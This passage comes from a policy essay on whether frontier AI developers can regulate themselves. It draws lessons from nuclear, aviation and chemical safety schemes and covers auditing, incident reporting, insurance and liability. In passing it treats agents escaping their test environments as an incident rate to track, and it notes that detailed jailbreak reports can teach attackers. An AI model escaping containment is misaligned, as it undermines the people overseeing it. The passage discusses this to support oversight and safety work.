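With six members, the Forum is much smaller than INPO was at its founding, which should make cooperation easier. A small group also lowers the risk from the "unilateralist's curse" that Trout describes, in which a mistake by any one well-meaning actor deciding independently is enough to cause harm. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 26% with six developers and about 54% with 15. Developers that compare their findings before a release can catch some of these mistakes,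 so information sharing would be useful even if none of them cut corners.

Keeping the membership stable is harder. INPO managed it partly because the American nuclear industry did not expand for three decades, so there were few newcomers to recruit. Some have now arrived, but several are hesitating to join. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that these companies question anything that doesn't directly add to their profits. An AI startup racing to release its first frontier model would probably think the same way.

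### Competition for customers

AI developers compete for the same customers. Regulated utilities in 1979 did not, so a visiting engineer from another utility couldn't use what she learned to win customers. Trout argues that competition encourages some kinds of safety work and discourages others. A company will gain users by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts but not by preventing a rare catastrophe, and work on the latter may let a rival get ahead. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes, also warns that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation in AI.

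Competing firms can still collaborate on some safety work. Airlines pool flight data through ASIAS, and INPO kept its members after many reactors began selling power in competitive markets. In both cases, the firms share information that is of little commercial use to a rival. The same is true of a warning about a jailbreak. AI developers would find peer evaluation much harder to copy, because a team that examined how a developer trains its models would see that developer's most valuable secrets.

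Outside auditors could take the place of peers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts access to a company's models, training processes, governance records and staff. Only some of the auditors would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, much as INPO looks at a plant's management as well as its equipment.

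An auditor has less reason than a peer to be strict, because an accident at the audited company would not shut down the auditor's own operations, and that company may be paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditing also doesn't create the embarrassment among peers that INPO relies on, unless developers agree to show one another the results.

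### What to measure

INPO can judge safety against agreed objectives and by counting emergency shutdowns, and aviation analysts can use accident rates. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. INPO could also wait two years between visits because reactors change slowly, whereas AI models improve so quickly that they can change while an auditor is checking them before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

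Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels according to how much confidence they justify. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They argue that the leading developers should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels was feasible in January 2026.

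Some of this can improve with practice. According to its *Annual Report* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum has groups working on biological risks, cyber risks, model security and companies' safety frameworks. Hatz describes a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. They could start with a narrow measure, such as how often agents escape their test environments per million runs. A developer knows how many runs it has made, as an airline knows how many flights it has recorded, so it could calculate the rate and see whether it was falling.

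*Beyond Training* notes that the aviation industry accepts that some failures will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one. AI developers could learn in the same way from an agent's harmless escape from a test, but they could not rely on this approach if the first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

### A regulator behind the scheme

INPO can rely on embarrassment partly because the NRC can close a plant. According to research that Trout cites, self-regulation in the nuclear industry also needs a constant threat of stricter rules to survive. Voluntary schemes in AI have much weaker regulation behind them. Three states have laws on frontier AI, but in December 2026 the federal bills were still proposals.

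The leading developers have all published plans for a federal role. Google's plan would create a federally supervised regulatory organisation for frontier models and a separate regime for ordinary consumer and business uses, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA's.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described in much more detail how federal law would override state laws than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Most of what the plan needed to work did not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it. If Congress enacted the override first, it would remove the protection of state laws before a federal replacement was working.

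RAND warns that overly strict government security requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. This is a good reason to choose requirements carefully, but it doesn't show that a voluntary scheme can work without a regulator. The companies planning the Standards Authority are going ahead without a government supervisor, and the older schemes offer little support for this approach. Even Responsible Care, which had no compulsory outside checks for its first 15 years, operated alongside laws on chemical releases and accidents.

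### Safe reporting and a neutral host

ASRS, the aviation reporting system, has a neutral host and protects people who report. Lawmakers could give an AI reporting system both features. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends creating an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on ASRS, and calls this the cheapest of its four proposals.

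NIST sets technical standards and, like NASA, does not punish companies. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, where all three bills in Congress would put the new AI regulator. Developers might then distrust it, as pilots distrusted the FAA's own reporting scheme in 1975. Congress could reduce the problem by forbidding NIST to tell the regulator who sent a report.

AI would also need a different promise of protection. Pilots fear losing their licences, so the FAA can reassure them by waiving a suspension. AI engineers, who have no licence to lose, are more likely to worry about being fired, and their employers are more likely to worry about lawsuits. The promise therefore has to bind companies and courts as well as the regulator. California's 2025 law already protects some employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers. Brundage and colleagues would also legally protect outsiders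 who test or audit models in good faith, as long as auditors follow established good practice.

Another difficulty is deciding how much to publish. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot compares a proposed AI reporting system with ASRS, whose database and newsletter are open to every pilot. The pilot accepts that there are legitimate reasons to withhold some findings about AI, but warns against treating damage to a company's reputation as a danger to the public.

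Deciding what to publish is harder in AI than in aviation. A report about a confusing chart helps pilots and is useless to an attacker, but a detailed report of a jailbreak also shows attackers how to repeat it. The organization hosting the reports could publish what kind of failure happened and how often, and give the details only to people who can fix it. The Frontier Model Forum is poorly placed to make these decisions because its members fund it and sit on its board.

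### Insurance and liability

Trout reports that a utility must belong to INPO to buy cover from NEIL, the insurer that utilities jointly own. He also reports that INPO's inspections influence NEIL's premiums, though the utilities' published documents don't confirm this. Trout wants a similar arrangement for frontier AI. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

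He first notes that a company insured against an accident has less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore makes an industry safer only if insurers do more to prevent accidents than the cover does to encourage carelessness. Insurers can inspect customers, charge risky ones more, make them pay part of any loss or refuse to cover them. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, they have a reason to do so because an insurer that has sold a policy profits from any further reduction in risk. Car insurers, for example, have invested in headlight design.

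Trout sees little case for compulsory insurance against ordinary AI failures, because insurers already cover many of them. He sees a stronger case for compulsory insurance against catastrophes. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear or radiological harm, and they limit the payment for any one claim. He estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover.

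The standard argument for compulsory insurance is that a company too poor to pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Trout has made this argument but now thinks other problems are at least as serious. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The largest developers could pay that much, and some of the startups he worried about in 2025 have since become far richer. He is more concerned about the race for customers, overconfident founders and the industry's shared reputation. He also argues that companies spend too little on safety research because their rivals benefit from it without paying.

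He proposes that the government require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual like NEIL. The members would vote for its board and jointly fund safety research, and the mandate would shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust law. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because no outsider would then have money at stake.

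The nuclear industry provides only weak evidence that mutual insurers are better than other insurers at getting an industry to cooperate. Before Three Mile Island, operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, and it did not prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better. But the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) appeared at about the same time as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and tougher federal inspections, so nobody can tell how much NEIL contributed.

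A mutual with so few members would also struggle to pay a large claim. If six developers each had a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $20 billion, each would have to pay $200 million a year to cover the expected losses, or $1.2 billion in total. The mutual would need almost 17 years to save enough for one claim, and there would be about a 63% chance of an accident before then. It would have to start with a lot of capital, share the risk with other insurers or bill its members after an accident, as the nuclear scheme does.

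Sceptics doubt that insurers would make developers more careful. According to Trout, they point to insurers that underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but not control it. An AI mutual with no competitors would not need to cut prices to win business. But the companies that owned it would also pay the premiums, and might all prefer them low.

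Insurance also depends on liability. According to comments on a draft policy report published by the Institute for Law & AI, insurance probably won't work without it. A company that will never have to pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Trout thinks insurance would work best if victims did not have to prove fault, or if the law made a single party responsible for all the damage. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would move in this direction.

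### Foreign and open-weight developers

INPO's programmes reach plants outside the United States, in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The Forum, by contrast, has no Chinese member.

Hatz describes Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because each risked exposing sensitive information. If the same is true of AI, developers in rival countries could exchange simple warnings about a type of attack long before they would allow each other's inspectors in.

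Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. A day later, Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council. Neither call has yet produced a counterpart to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams into plants around the world.

Open-weight models, which users can download, have no close parallel in the nuclear industry. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user when it learns of a jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have. Warnings are therefore most useful to open-weight developers before release, but the Forum shares its warnings only among its members.

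### What contracts and laws can supply

Developers could create some of the missing features by contract. They could choose a neutral host, give auditors real access, agree on grounds for expelling a member, and hold a yearly meeting at which chief executives see one another's audit results. They need legislation to protect them from lawsuits, give a regulator the power to stop them, and make rivals join. No contract or national law can slow the technology everywhere or recall a downloaded model.

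Laws can imitate some of the other missing conditions. Congress could make every developer help pay for a catastrophe caused by any one of them, so that their shared fate depended less on public opinion. It imposed this arrangement on nuclear operators in 1975, but, as Trout points out, they did not start to police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. Congress could also require every developer to run the same safety tests, so that none could get ahead by skipping them, though they would still compete in everything else.

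| Feature | Older cases | Frontier AI, December 2026 | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong in nuclear power, changeable in chemicals | Uncertain | Law, in part, by sharing the cost of accidents |
| Few, stable members | All US nuclear utilities; large gaps offshore | Six in the Forum; xAI and all Chinese developers outside | Law could compel US developers to join |
| Limited competition | Nuclear utilities at first; never airlines | Intense competition | Law, in part, through common safety tests |
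| Agreed practice and measures | INPO's objectives; aviation accident rates | Disputed and changing fast | Research and joint standards |
| Regulatory backstop | NRC and FAA | State laws; federal bills pending | Law |
| Protection for people who report | ASRS; missing from the offshore system | Some state protection from retaliation | Law and company policy |
| Neutral host | NASA and MITRE | The Forum, which its members control | Contract or law |
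| Insurance and liability | NEIL sees INPO's evaluations | Catastrophes largely uninsured | Law |
| Foreign developers | World Association of Nuclear Operators | Calls for international standards | Agreements between companies or governments |
| Open-weight developers | No close parallel | Nobody can recall downloaded copies | Checks before release |
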